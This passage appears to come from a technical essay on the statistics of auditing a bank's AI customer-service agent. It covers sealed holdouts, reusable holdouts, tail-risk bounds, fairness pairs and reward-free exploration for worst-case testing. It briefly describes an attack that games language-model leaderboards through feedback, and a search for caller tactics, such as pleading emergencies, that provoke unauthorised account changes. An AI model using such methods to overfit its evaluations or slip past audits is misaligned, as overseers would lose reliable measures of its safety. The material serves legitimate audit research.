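A simpler precaution is to seal part of the archive before anyone reads it. Someone other than the rule's author randomly assigns half the customers to the sealed part. Assigning by customer keeps each person's conversations in the same part. The author reads the open part freely, writes the rule and freezes it. The auditor then opens the sealed part and scores it once.

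With 18,445 sealed conversations, the answer is within one percentage point of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, however the author used the open part. If the open part is the same size, the total is about 37,000 conversations, compared with 3.5 million for an author who reads everything. But the author sees only half of the incidents, which matters when there are few.

The sealed part can also be used for only one round. If its result leads the regulator to revise the rule, the revised rule needs another sealed set. Testing ten successive rules with 95 per cent confidence overall would require ten sets of about 30,000 conversations, or 300,000 in total. Ten rules fixed together could share a single set of 30,000.

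Analysts often reuse their held-back data, and an experiment in a 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues shows how this can mislead them. The researchers generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, and held back half of the records. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. No predictor can be right more than 50 per cent of the time on such data, but this one scored over 63 per cent on the held-back half. The researchers had already used that half to choose the attributes, so it was no longer an independent check. An auditor who combines hundreds of weak warning signs into one "risky conversation" score could make the same mistake.

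### Collecting fresh data

If the agent is still running, the auditor can read the whole archive, then freeze the rule and wait for new conversations. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that propose changes to themselves. It applies the union bound across all the proposed changes and measures, which is valid only if each change is frozen before collection of its audit sample begins.

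The auditor also can't look at the new results every week and stop as soon as they seem conclusive, because each look is another chance to be misled. Confidence sequences remain valid however often the auditor looks, but their margins of error are wider.

Fresh data can also give a different answer for reasons unrelated to how the rule was chosen. Researchers have built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones and not because researchers had overused the old sets. Likewise, if the harm rate is 3 per cent in the archive and 2 per cent in the fresh data, the rule may have fitted the archive too closely, or the bank's customers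 may have changed. A sealed half from the same months avoids this ambiguity.

### Reusing held-back data safely

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues lets an analyst check many successive criteria against one sealed set. Their algorithm, called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the sealed data and works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a criterion, and the algorithm computes its average score on the open data and on the sealed data.
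2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the average from the open data. The analyst learns almost nothing about the sealed data.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the sealed average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Only criteria that fit the open data too closely count towards the limit on reusing the sealed set. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63 per cent and gave a valid one. In theory, the number of criteria it can check grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

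The guarantee is much less useful at the scale of an audit. With an error of 0.01, 95 per cent confidence, 100 criteria and a budget of one, the formula in the original proof requires about 138 million sealed conversations. Using a fresh sample for each criterion would take about 4.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend their constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

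Later researchers improved the constants, but Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that even their own optimised worst-case bounds beat simply splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large. They propose Guess and Check, in which the analyst produces an estimate and a margin of error by any method, and the algorithm tests them on held-out data. Each failed guess makes later guesses harder to confirm. In their experiments, this method improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude and beat splitting even for modest samples.

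*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the best method depends largely on the number of rounds in which one question depends on earlier answers. With few rounds, splitting the data or using the reusable holdout can give low error. A regulator who revises a rule two or three times has few rounds, and splitting is easier to explain to a court.

Most of these methods also assume that the data are complete before analysis begins, which is a problem when an archive keeps growing. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, prove the first guarantees for analysts who ask questions while data are still arriving. For questions asked in batches, the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of questions, rather than in direct proportion as it does with splitting. But they assume that every record comes from the same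 distribution, so the guarantees no longer hold once the agent is updated.

There is also a computational limit. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can validly answer more than roughly n³ adaptive questions from n records. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to roughly n². For 18,445 conversations, n² is about 340 million questions, far more than any committee will ask, though an automated search for criteria might get closer.

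A more practical danger arises when an auditor tests successive versions of an agent on the same sealed conversations and reports the results to the developer. The evidence on ordinary reuse is fairly reassuring. An analysis of more than a hundred public machine learning competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting to a reused test set, although Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that such competitions frequently reveal significant overfitting.

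Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this reassurance may not extend to tests with several criteria. They study a leaderboard whose users can weight the criteria as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, it grows with √k, because many more submissions can be "best" under some weighting and each new best reveals something about the test.

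They also attacked four language model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems that randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to build a final system. When the leaderboard published a system's task-by-task scores unless an earlier system had matched or beaten it on every task, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 95 per cent of trials. When it published only new records in the overall score, this happened in 48.5 per cent. It's unclear how often ordinary development runs into this problem, but an auditor who wants to reuse a sealed set has good reason to give developers as little detail as possible.

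### Formulas and ratings

So far, the auditor has been able to compute the score of any conversation from the record, as with the criterion "The agent changed an account while the caller was unverified." For a criterion such as "The agent's reply was misleading," the auditor may have to ask people to rate the recorded conversations, and two raters may disagree about the same one.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difference affects how much data a learner needs. (They use "task-agnostic" for criteria known only through observed scores, whereas other researchers use it as a synonym for reward-agnostic.) If the criteria are formulas, the learner only has to learn how the environment behaves, which is the same for every criterion, so a large enough dataset can serve any number of them. If the learner sees only sampled scores,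 it must also estimate each criterion separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that the data needed then grows at least with the logarithm of the number of criteria, so any fixed amount becomes too little as criteria are added.

The proof uses an environment that the learner fully understands and in which actions don't affect what happens next, so the only difficulty is noise in the scores. With more criteria, noise is more likely to make the wrong action look best for at least one of them.

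A similar problem arises when scoring a fixed agent. Suppose raters answer 10,000 different questions about each of 18,445 conversations, and every answer is in effect an independent coin flip. The true average for every question is 50 per cent, but about 66 of the 10,000 estimates will be off by more than a percentage point. Knowing exactly how common each kind of conversation is wouldn't reduce these errors, because they come from the raters. For formulas, though, accurate frequencies for the 1,000 kinds are enough to answer every question.

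The union-bound formula still applies to a list of rated criteria fixed independently of the data, as long as the ratings lie between 0 and 1 and are independent across conversations. More ratings reduce the noise but don't correct a bias that all the raters share.

An auditor who has kept the transcripts can hire raters to score them years later. But if a bank never asked its customers whether they felt misled, it can't recover their answers from the transcripts.

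A language model that grades transcripts, like the one Nubank uses, is closer to a formula because the auditor can run it on any conversation, old or new. But the auditor still needs human ratings of a sample to find out how often people would agree with the model's verdicts.

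## Scoring a fixed system on many criteria

Even an auditor who can score every recorded conversation may need more data, depending on what the scores are for. The auditor can estimate how often the account agent makes unauthorised changes using only data on what the agent does, but finding a safer way for it to behave also requires data on what would happen if it acted differently.

### Why evaluation takes less data than optimisation

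The three-state agent never refers an unverified caller to a human, so that action has zero occupancy and adds nothing to the agent's value under any additive criterion. An auditor scoring the agent can therefore ignore the action, but an engineer looking for the safest policy has to consider it, because referring unverified callers might be best.

The agent reaches only 12 combinations of step, state and action, which are the nonzero entries in the occupancy table. If a criterion gives each combination a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible criteria. By the union bound, about 60,000 conversations are enough to estimate the agent's scores on all of them at once, with 95 per cent confidence that every error is at most 1 per cent of the highest possible score. The same conversations cover every criterion with rewards between 0 and 1, since each of those is a weighted average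 of the 4,096. The auditor could therefore choose the criteria after reading the data.

The theorem behind Steier's auditing example concerns optimisation. It requires a number of runs proportional to S²A/ε² times a power of the run's length, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A lower bound shows that the factor S² is unavoidable for any method that must work for every reward.

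That figure doesn't apply to a regulator that only has to score a deployed system. If the regulator watches the system run and scores it on a fixed list of criteria, the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on S or A. If it wants to score the system on every additive criterion at once, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of combinations the system reaches.

The theorem would also give the regulator optimal policies, which don't show whether the deployed agent is safe. For the criterion of unauthorised changes, one optimal policy is to refer every caller to a human, which is a suggestion for redesigning the agent. The auditing example therefore doesn't justify exploration that covers every possible policy. Steier similarly advises that when the data cover the relevant states poorly, practitioners should estimate a policy's value, with an interval, instead of trying to improve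 the policy.

Optimisation can also require a lot of data when the alternatives are close. Russo and Vannella, in *Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification* (2024), study how to find the best policy for every reward on a known list. In their bound, the data needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best action and the next best, so halving the gap quadruples the data. An auditor estimating the value of one policy doesn't have to settle such near-ties, and neither does an engineer who would accept any policy within ε of the best. In their experiments, exploring for a sufficiently diverse list of rewards also produced good policies for rewards that weren't on the list, which is encouraging for late criteria.

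### Evaluating several policies at once

Suppose an auditor is comparing three versions of the account agent in a simulated bank, each against its own list of criteria. Running each version separately can waste data, because a conversation with one version may also show how the bank's systems respond to actions that another version would take. Russo and Pacchiano study how to choose actions so that a single stream of data can be used to evaluate all the versions.

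Their learner knows the policies and the criteria in advance, but it acts in an environment whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The learner must estimate each policy's value from every state, not only from the usual starting point. For the account agent, this would include the expected harm after a caller has failed two checks.

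The learner has to estimate where each action leads, but errors in that estimate matter only if the possible next states differ in value. Suppose the agent checks a caller's identity and the check succeeds two times in three. A state's value here is its expected future harm, which is 0.1 if the caller is verified and 0.4 if not, so the average value after a check is 0.2. The *value deviation* of a state is its value minus this average, or −0.1 for the verified state and +0.2 for the unverified one. If the learner's estimate of the success rate is off by ten percentage points, its estimate of future harm is off by 0.03. If both states had a value of 0.2, the same error would not affect the estimate of future harm.

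Russo and Pacchiano use these deviations to derive a lower bound on the amount of data needed. They consider alternative environments that would produce similar data, but in which at least one policy's value under one of its criteria differs by more than 2ε. With a gap that large, no single estimate can be within ε of the true value in both environments. The learner can't give a reliable answer until the data rule out every such alternative.

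How quickly the data rule out an alternative model depends on how much its transition probabilities differ from the true ones and how often the learner visits the states where they differ. The best learner arranges its visits to rule out the hardest alternative as quickly as possible. This yields a number T* such that, as δ shrinks towards zero, any valid method needs on average at least T* × ln(1/δ) steps. Each tenfold cut in δ then adds about 2.3 × T* steps to this minimum.

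With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, no confusable environment exists if every deviation is at most 0.0056 in size. At least one exists if any deviation exceeds 0.111, as in the identity check. If the largest deviation is between those figures, there may or may not be one.

Computing T* exactly is hard, so Russo and Pacchiano replace it with a larger quantity that is easier to minimise:

U = the maximum, over policies, criteria and states, of γ²ρ² / (4ε²(1 − γ)²ω).

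Here ρ is the largest deviation at a state, and ω is the share of steps in which the learner takes the policy's action in that state. Because the formula takes a maximum, the amount of data needed depends on the hardest combination of policy and criterion, not the sum over all combinations. Each recorded step counts towards every combination that depends on it.

For a single agent, this greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The average value after any action lies between the lowest and highest values, so the largest deviation at every state is at least half the difference between them. By this formula, scoring one agent on a whole list of criteria therefore takes at most four times as much data as scoring it on the hardest criterion alone. It also follows that the learner can't neglect any state, so the state that is hardest to reach tends to determine how much data is needed. With several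 agents, the reduction is smaller if they act differently in the same state, because the learner has to divide its visits among their actions.

The formula has an explicit solution when the list contains every criterion that gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. For two states s and s′, the learner compares how often the policy would visit each state starting from s′ with how often it would starting from whatever state follows s. The hardest criterion gives 1 to every state that the policy would visit more often from s′, and 0 to the rest. Auditing under every such criterion is therefore a precisely defined task.

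### How the learner samples and when it stops

The ideal pattern of visits depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know at the start. Russo and Pacchiano adapt an algorithm called MR-NaS, from the earlier paper with Vannella, which works as follows:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the steps so far.
2. It computes the pattern of visits that would minimise U if those estimates were correct.
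3. It usually picks its next action according to that pattern. It occasionally picks another, but less often as its visits to the current state accumulate.
4. It stops when the number of steps exceeds U, computed from the current estimates and visit counts, multiplied by a threshold that rises as δ falls.

To meet the guarantee, the algorithm uses ε/2 instead of ε, which quadruples the data needed. As δ approaches zero, the average number of steps is at most 4U* × ln(1/δ), where U* is the smallest achievable U.

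At ordinary confidence levels the algorithm stops much later than this limit suggests, because the threshold also contains a term that grows with the number of states and actions. After a million steps spread evenly over 15 states with two actions each, the threshold is about 3,690, and δ = 0.05 contributes only 3 of that.

Russo and Pacchiano tested the method in four small environments with 11 to 31 states, running a million steps with each of 30 random seeds. One was RiverSwim, a chain of states with a current that hinders movement in one direction, so a learner that acts at random rarely reaches the upstream end. The others were a river with a fork, a pair of separate chains, and an environment with up to 30 actions, some of which seldom lead to a new state. For each seed, the learner evaluated three randomly chosen policies.

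The researchers compared MR-NaS with SF-NR, GVFExplorer and two simple mixtures of the audited policies with random actions. SF-NR follows changes in its own estimates of future visits, and GVFExplorer favours actions whose returns vary most. MR-NaS was accurate in all four environments, while SF-NR and GVFExplorer had mixed results. GVFExplorer did worse where random actions seldom reach some of the rewards, because its calculation leaves out how the choice of actions changes which states come next. In the tests that allowed every reward, the researchers measured the average error over criteria that reward a single state, so those results don't show how large the error was on the hardest criterion.

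The method suits a simulated bank better than a live agent. It assumes a finite number of states and a *communicating* environment, where the learner can get from any state to any other. If one mistake closes an account for good, the auditor must be able to reset the simulation. The audited policies are also deterministic, whereas language model agents often behave somewhat randomly. Since whole conversations rarely repeat, the auditor would first have to group them into a manageable number of states.

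An auditor can sometimes collect better data by running a policy other than the audited agent. If the agent never returns to some state, the auditor can't learn its value there from the agent's own runs, although an auditor who only wants the average over ordinary conversations doesn't need that value. In *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) design a single data-gathering policy for several target policies. They prove that, under certain conditions, it evaluates each target more accurately than running that target would, with many times fewer samples. An auditor can use this method in a test environment but not on an existing archive.

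### Criteria that are not averages

An average can hide the harm a regulator cares about. Suppose agent A costs customers $1 in every conversation, while agent B costs $10,000 in one conversation in 10,000 and nothing in the rest. Both agents cost customers an average of $1 per conversation.

| Loss per conversation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1 | $1 |
| Standard deviation | $0 | about $100 |
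| 99th percentile | $1 | $0 |
| Average over the worst 1 per cent | $1 | $100 |

The last row is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of tail risk. Agent B looks safer than agent A by the 99th percentile, but its CVaR is a hundred times worse.

An occupancy table isn't enough for criteria like these. The three-state agent repeats an identity check 351 times per 1,000 conversations, but that total could come from 351 conversations with one repeat or from fewer conversations, some with two. The auditor needs a separate tally for each conversation.

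*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to learning systems. Its method learns how occupancies vary from run to run, not just their average. Given a reward afterwards, it can estimate the whole distribution of scores, including tail risk, without more data. In one example, an agent in a T-shaped maze turns right half the time, left a third of the time and back a sixth of the time. The method keeps these three routes separate, whereas the average occupancy blends them. The reward must be a fixed function of the state, because if it is partly random, two runs through the same states can score differently and a record of visits no longer determines the distribution of scores.

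### Bounding every summary of a score at once

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) shows how to get reliable bounds on the average, variance, percentiles and CVaR of a score from one calculation. The method can use data from a different policy by giving more weight to runs that the audited policy would have been more likely to produce. It is simplest when the data come from the audited agent.

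The method starts with the distribution function F(x), the probability that a run scores x or less. The auditor estimates F(x) as the share of recorded runs that score x or less, then computes confidence intervals for it at a few chosen values of x, dividing the allowed error probability δ among them. Since F never decreases, these intervals also limit it everywhere else. For example, if at least 90 per cent of conversations cost $50 or less, then at least 90 per cent cost $60 or less. Together, the limits form a band that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor can then bound any summary of the score by finding its largest and smallest possible values among the distributions within the band.

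All these bounds hold simultaneously because they come from the same band. The auditor can therefore wait until after seeing the data to choose which summary of the score to report: the median, the variance or the CVaR. If the auditor changes the definition of loss, the new score needs its own band and share of δ.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommender system and a grid of locations. Its bounds on the average were competitive with those of a method designed only for averages, and its bounds on the variance often needed about a tenth as much data as those of a specialised method. Bounds on the variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median, because the variance and CVaR depend heavily on rare, extreme scores.

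The method can also allow for a change in customers. If the auditor assumes that F has shifted by at most two percentage points since the data were collected, widening the band by two points on each side keeps the guarantee. But the auditor can't check that assumption with the old data.

Related work covers many risk measures with a simpler calculation. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) treats single decisions, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends this to sequences of decisions. If the estimate of F is off by at most ε, the error in the risk measure is at most L × ε, where L is the measure's sensitivity to changes in F.

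If no loss can exceed $10,000, L is 10,000 for the average and 1,000,000 for the average over the worst 1 per cent (the CVaR). An error of 0.01 in F therefore allows an error of $100 in the average but $10,000 in the CVaR, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless. No such L exists for percentiles. If 0.9 per cent of conversations cost $10,000 and the rest cost nothing, the 99th percentile is zero, but raising that share to 1.1 per cent makes it $10,000.

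Recent results suggest that learning a whole distribution need not take much more data than learning its average. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves this for methods that approximate values with linear formulas. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks that take the percentile as an input.

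These results are less reassuring for rare harms. Both papers measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form averages the mistake over all percentiles. By that measure, an estimate that missed agent B's $10,000 losses entirely would be off by only $1.

### When no harm has appeared

In 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 conversations, agent B's loss would not occur, and the agent would seem to cost customers nothing. An auditor therefore needs to know how much harm an agent could still cause when the sample shows none.

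If the true rate of a harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, the source of the earlier figure of 3,000 clean conversations. After 10,000 clean conversations, a rate of 3 in 10,000 is still possible. If the bank's agent handles a million conversations a month, that could mean 300 cases in that time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean conversations.

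This is still much tighter than the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 conversations. If no loss can exceed $10,000 and none has occurred in 10,000 conversations, the average loss is at most $3 and the CVaR for the worst 1 per cent is at most $300.

If one case occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the auditor checks 100 criteria fixed in advance and finds no cases under any of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that all 100 rates are below 7.6/n.

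The rule assumes that the conversations are independent. If an auditor simulates 100 customers in 100 conversations each, and the harm depends mainly on who the customer is, the record is closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000, and the bound is closer to 3 per cent. The rule also assumes that the scorer catches every case of the harm. If it misses half of them, the bound for 10,000 independent conversations doubles to 6 in 10,000.

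An auditor who can restart an archived agent partway through a conversation can get a much smaller upper bound on the rate of harm. Suppose a harm can occur only after a caller has failed three identity checks, which happens in 1 per cent of conversations. Only about 100 of 10,000 ordinary conversations would then be relevant. If the auditor instead starts 10,000 tests from a representative set of moments just after the third failure and sees no harm, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000 from that point and 3 in a million overall. But this works only if the auditor is right that the harm can't occur without three failed checks.

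### Whether similar customers get similar treatment

Some criteria concern more than one conversation. A regulator might require that two customers with the same request and the same history get the same treatment, even if their names suggest different ethnic origins. No per-step reward can express this requirement, however much memory the state contains, because each reward depends on only one conversation.

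Suppose one agent flips a hidden coin each morning to decide whether to refer all of that day's customers to a human or serve them all itself. A second agent flips a coin for each customer. Under both agents, each customer has a 50 per cent chance of being referred, so any score for single conversations has the same distribution. But two similar customers who call on the same day always get the same treatment from the first agent, while the second treats them differently half the time.

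The same problem arises with failures that affect many customers at once. A failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that one conversation in a hundred fails, scattered over time, or that every conversation fails on one day in a hundred.

Comparing group averages doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the customers in each of two groups are under 40, and the agent refers only the younger customers in one group and only the older customers in the other. Both groups have a 50 per cent referral rate, but the agent treats any two customers of the same age differently if they are from different groups.

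The auditor can make the criterion additive by treating two conversations as one run and scoring the pair 1 if the treatments differ and 0 if they don't. The usual sample-size rules, including the rule of three, then apply to independent pairs.

Ordinary records rarely contain suitable pairs, because customers phrase their requests differently and have different histories. The auditor usually has to create them by sending the agent the same request twice with only the name changed. Since the agent's replies may be partly random, the auditor should also send some requests twice unchanged. If 5 per cent of the unchanged pairs and 12 per cent of the altered pairs get different treatment, the difference of seven percentage points is evidence that the name affects treatment.

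Someone has to decide which customers count as similar before the auditor can create the pairs. If that decision comes after data collection ends, even a complete archive of ordinary conversations may not be enough, and the auditor will need access to the agent itself.

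## Exploring without a reward to find worst cases

An auditor with access to the agent can also act as the caller and search for the worst thing that anyone could make it do, even if no one defines harm until the tests are over. This search requires data on every route a caller could follow, including routes that no honest customer has a reason to try.

Testers who pick their messages at random won't find most of these routes. If an attack takes ten messages, and only one of ten kinds of message continues it at each point, random testers would complete it on average once in ten billion conversations. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by having the learner work out how to reach each situation before it starts recording data.

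### Learning to reach every state

The simplified bank agent can illustrate their algorithm. Suppose an unverified caller can do three things at each step, with these results:

| Caller's choice | Unauthorised change | Becomes verified | Stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the identity check honestly | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Fail the check on purpose | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Fail the check and plead an emergency | 40% | 0% | 60% |

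Once a caller is verified, the conversation closes at the next step. Split the "closed" state in two, according to whether the agent made an unauthorised change, and add a fourth step to show how the third one turned out. This gives S = 4 states, A = 3 actions and H = 4 steps. The learner, which plays the caller, doesn't know the percentages. It proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one state and one step as a goal, such as "verified at step 3", and gives itself one point for being there and nothing for anything else. It then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that reach the goal as often as possible.
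2. It repeats this for every combination of state and step.
3. It changes each policy so that, on reaching its goal, the policy picks an action at random. Every action therefore gets tried there.
4. It puts all the policies in a pool. For each run that it records, it draws one policy from the pool at random and follows it.
5. It counts how often each action, in each state and at each step, led to each next state. These shares are its estimates of the transition probabilities.
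6. When someone supplies a reward function, it computes the best policy for the estimated probabilities, without any further runs.

The goals lead the learner to behaviour that ordinary records would seldom contain. The best way to be verified at step 3 is to fail the first check on purpose and answer the second honestly, which works 54 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary callers. The best way to be in the "unauthorised change" state at step 4 is to plead an emergency at every opportunity, so the learner tries pleading before anyone has said that an unauthorised change is a harm.

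If a committee now says so, the planner works backwards from the end. With one chance left, pleading succeeds in 40 per cent of conversations. With two chances left, it succeeds in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64 per cent, and with three in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 78.4 per cent. If the committee later decides that it also minds callers who tie up the agent, the planner can use the same data. The policy that most often ties up the agent is to fail every check without pleading, which leaves the caller unverified but still connected at step 4 in 72.9 per cent of conversations.

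### How well the recorded runs cover the agent

Some states are hard to reach under any policy, so the learner can't collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at a given step if at least one policy reaches it then with a probability above a small threshold. For a final error of order ε, they set the threshold at ε/(2SH²).

Their coverage guarantee applies to the significant states. If p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach such a state at a given step and take a given action there, the recorded runs do so with probability at least p/(2SAH).

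This number comes from how the algorithm builds its pool. There are SH goals, so a random draw picks a policy for the right goal with probability 1/(SH). Such policies reach the goal, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy. Once there, they take each action with probability 1/A. Multiplying these three factors gives 1/(2SAH).

In the bank example, 2SAH is 96. A caller can still be unverified at step 3 with probability 0.81, so at least 0.84 per cent of the recorded runs contain a plea for help at that step. That is about 84 pleas in 10,000 runs, compared with none in an archive of customers who never plead.

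The "half as often" guarantee depends on the choice of learning algorithm. If the best policy reaches a state only once in a thousand runs, a search with an error of one in a hundred might never reach it. Jin and colleagues use an existing algorithm, EULER, whose error shrinks when the best achievable score is low. The length of each search then grows in proportion to one over the significance threshold. With a standard algorithm, it would grow in proportion to one over the square of the threshold.

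Given enough recorded runs, the estimated model predicts the value of every policy under every reward to within ε. This guarantee is stronger than the search for a worst case needs, and it lets the auditor use the same data to score honest callers, confused callers or any mixture. The policy chosen by planning in the estimated model is within 3ε of the true best, with one ε each for error in the value of the true best policy, imperfect planning, and error in the value of the chosen policy.

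### Why a late reward costs more

Suppose one message can lead to any of 1,000 next states, each with a probability close to one in a thousand. If the auditor already has a reward function, they need to estimate only one number, the average score that follows the message. About 1/ε² trials are enough to estimate it to within ε.

If the reward can be anything and may be chosen after the data is collected, the estimates must be accurate for every subset of the 1,000 states at once, just as they must be when someone writes the criteria after reading the records. This takes about S/ε² trials.

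Jin and colleagues prove that no exploration algorithm can manage with less data by constructing a tree-shaped environment. The learner can reach any of the branch ends, whose number is proportional to S. Each action at each branch end leads to the same final states, but with its own nearly uniform probability distribution. A reward function can make any branch end the only one worth visiting, so the learner has to estimate the distributions accurately at all of them. That takes about S/ε² trials for each of A actions at each of about S branch ends, or S²A/ε² in total. If the final states keep giving reward until the run ends, small differences add up over H steps, and the number of trials needed grows by a factor of H².

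Ridel and Cohen add a waiting room at the start of the tree and let the spreads change from step to step. A reward function can now also make only one departure time good, so the learner has to study each branch end at about H different times. This raises the minimum number of trajectories to the order of S²AH³/ε², which the best known algorithms match. Li and colleagues had conjectured this result. The extra factor of H applies only if the environment can behave differently at different steps.

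### How much data each setting takes

An auditor who can list the criteria in advance needs far less data. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has M reward functions from the start and must find a nearly optimal policy for each. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³ log M/ε² trajectories, which is only a factor of log M more than the minimum for a single reward.

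The algorithm works in phases, and every learning run improves one shared model of the environment. For each reward on the list, it keeps an optimistic estimate of what its current policies achieve and a cautious estimate based on fresh runs. A wide gap between the two means that it still has too little data about that reward, so it explores for it more often in the next phase.

A committee may also know what it wants to measure but not how much each measure should count. Wu, Braverman and Yang, in *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2021), give the example of car passengers, some of whom want a smooth ride and others fast acceleration. If the d measures are fixed beforehand, their method replaces the extra factor of S with the smaller of d and S. The guarantee covers every possible weighting at once. A committee could therefore look at the data before deciding how to weigh unauthorised changes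 against leaked recovery codes, but it couldn't add a new measure at that stage.

Suppose a simulated bank has S = 1,000 states, A = 10 kinds of message and H = 10 steps. Each criterion gives up to one point per step, and the auditor accepts an error of ε = 0.5, which is 5 per cent of the maximum score. The list has either M = 1,000 rewards or d = 20 measures.

| What the auditor knows, and when | Order of trajectories | In the example | Source |
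|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, before collection | SAH³/ε² | 40 million | Steier |
| M rewards, before collection | SAH³ log M/ε² | 280 million | Chen and Zhang |
| M rewards, only after collection, but chosen independently of the data | SAH³ log M/ε² + S²AH⁴ log M/ε | 1.4 trillion | Ridel and Cohen |
| d measures before collection, their weights at any time | min(d, S) × SAH³/ε² | 800 million | Wu and colleagues |
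| Nothing before collection; any reward may follow, even one based on the data | S²AH³/ε² | 40 billion | Ridel and Cohen |

Preparing for a list of 1,000 rewards takes about 7 times as much data as preparing for one, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. Preparing for every possible reward takes 1,000 times as much.

In the third row, a hidden list seems to take more data than no list at all because of the second term in the formula, which becomes negligible only when ε is below about 1/(SH), or 0.0001 points in this example. At ε = 0.5, an auditor with a hidden list would do better to explore for every reward. This threshold is still a large improvement on the earlier algorithm of Li and colleagues, for which ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵.

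Much of this second term comes from learning how to explore. Jin and colleagues run a separate search for every goal, which would take on the order of 10²⁰ runs in the example. Ridel and Cohen replace these with one long search, in which the learner's bonus for trying an action falls each time it tries that action in the same state and step. Chen and Zhang avoid the extra term, but only for lists that the learner can see while it explores. They leave open whether this is possible for hidden lists. Hiding the list may therefore increase the number of runs needed to search for worst cases, unlike the number needed to score a fixed agent, at least with the methods analysed so far.

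The fourth row assumes that the environment's rules are the same at every step. If they aren't, H³ becomes H⁴ and the figure rises to 8 billion. The guarantee also holds only when ε is small enough.

The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so these figures are not estimates of how much data an audit would need. Chen and Zhang's theorem, for instance, contains the fourth power of a logarithm, which comes to about 86,000 in this example if δ = 0.05. The formulas are mainly useful for showing how the data requirement grows.

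In practice, far fewer runs can be enough. Chen and Zhang tested their algorithm on random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. When they lengthened the list of rewards from 4 to 128, the number of runs needed to reduce the average worst error to 0.1 rose from about 1,240 to 3,153. For 128 rewards, the formula in the table gives about 5 million. These environments were easy to explore because any state could follow any other, and an agent with a well-hidden weakness would be harder to test. The researchers also measured an average error over eight trials instead of requiring 95 per cent confidence.

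### When exploring for every reward pays off

Steier estimates that reward-free exploration becomes worthwhile once there are about as many rewards as states. This estimate needs correcting because Steier assumes a fresh exploration for each reward. Every run shows how the agent behaves, so an auditor has no reason to discard earlier runs when checking the next criterion.

If the auditor shares data across a list of M rewards, the amount needed grows with log M instead of M. With 1,000 states and 1,000 rewards, Steier's comparison is even, because exploring separately for each listed reward and exploring once for every possible reward both take 1,000 times as much data as a single reward. Sharing data across the list takes only about 7 times as much. Exploring for every possible reward takes less data than sharing only when log M is about as large as S, the number of states. For 1,000 states,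 that means a list of e¹⁰⁰⁰ rewards, a number with 435 digits.

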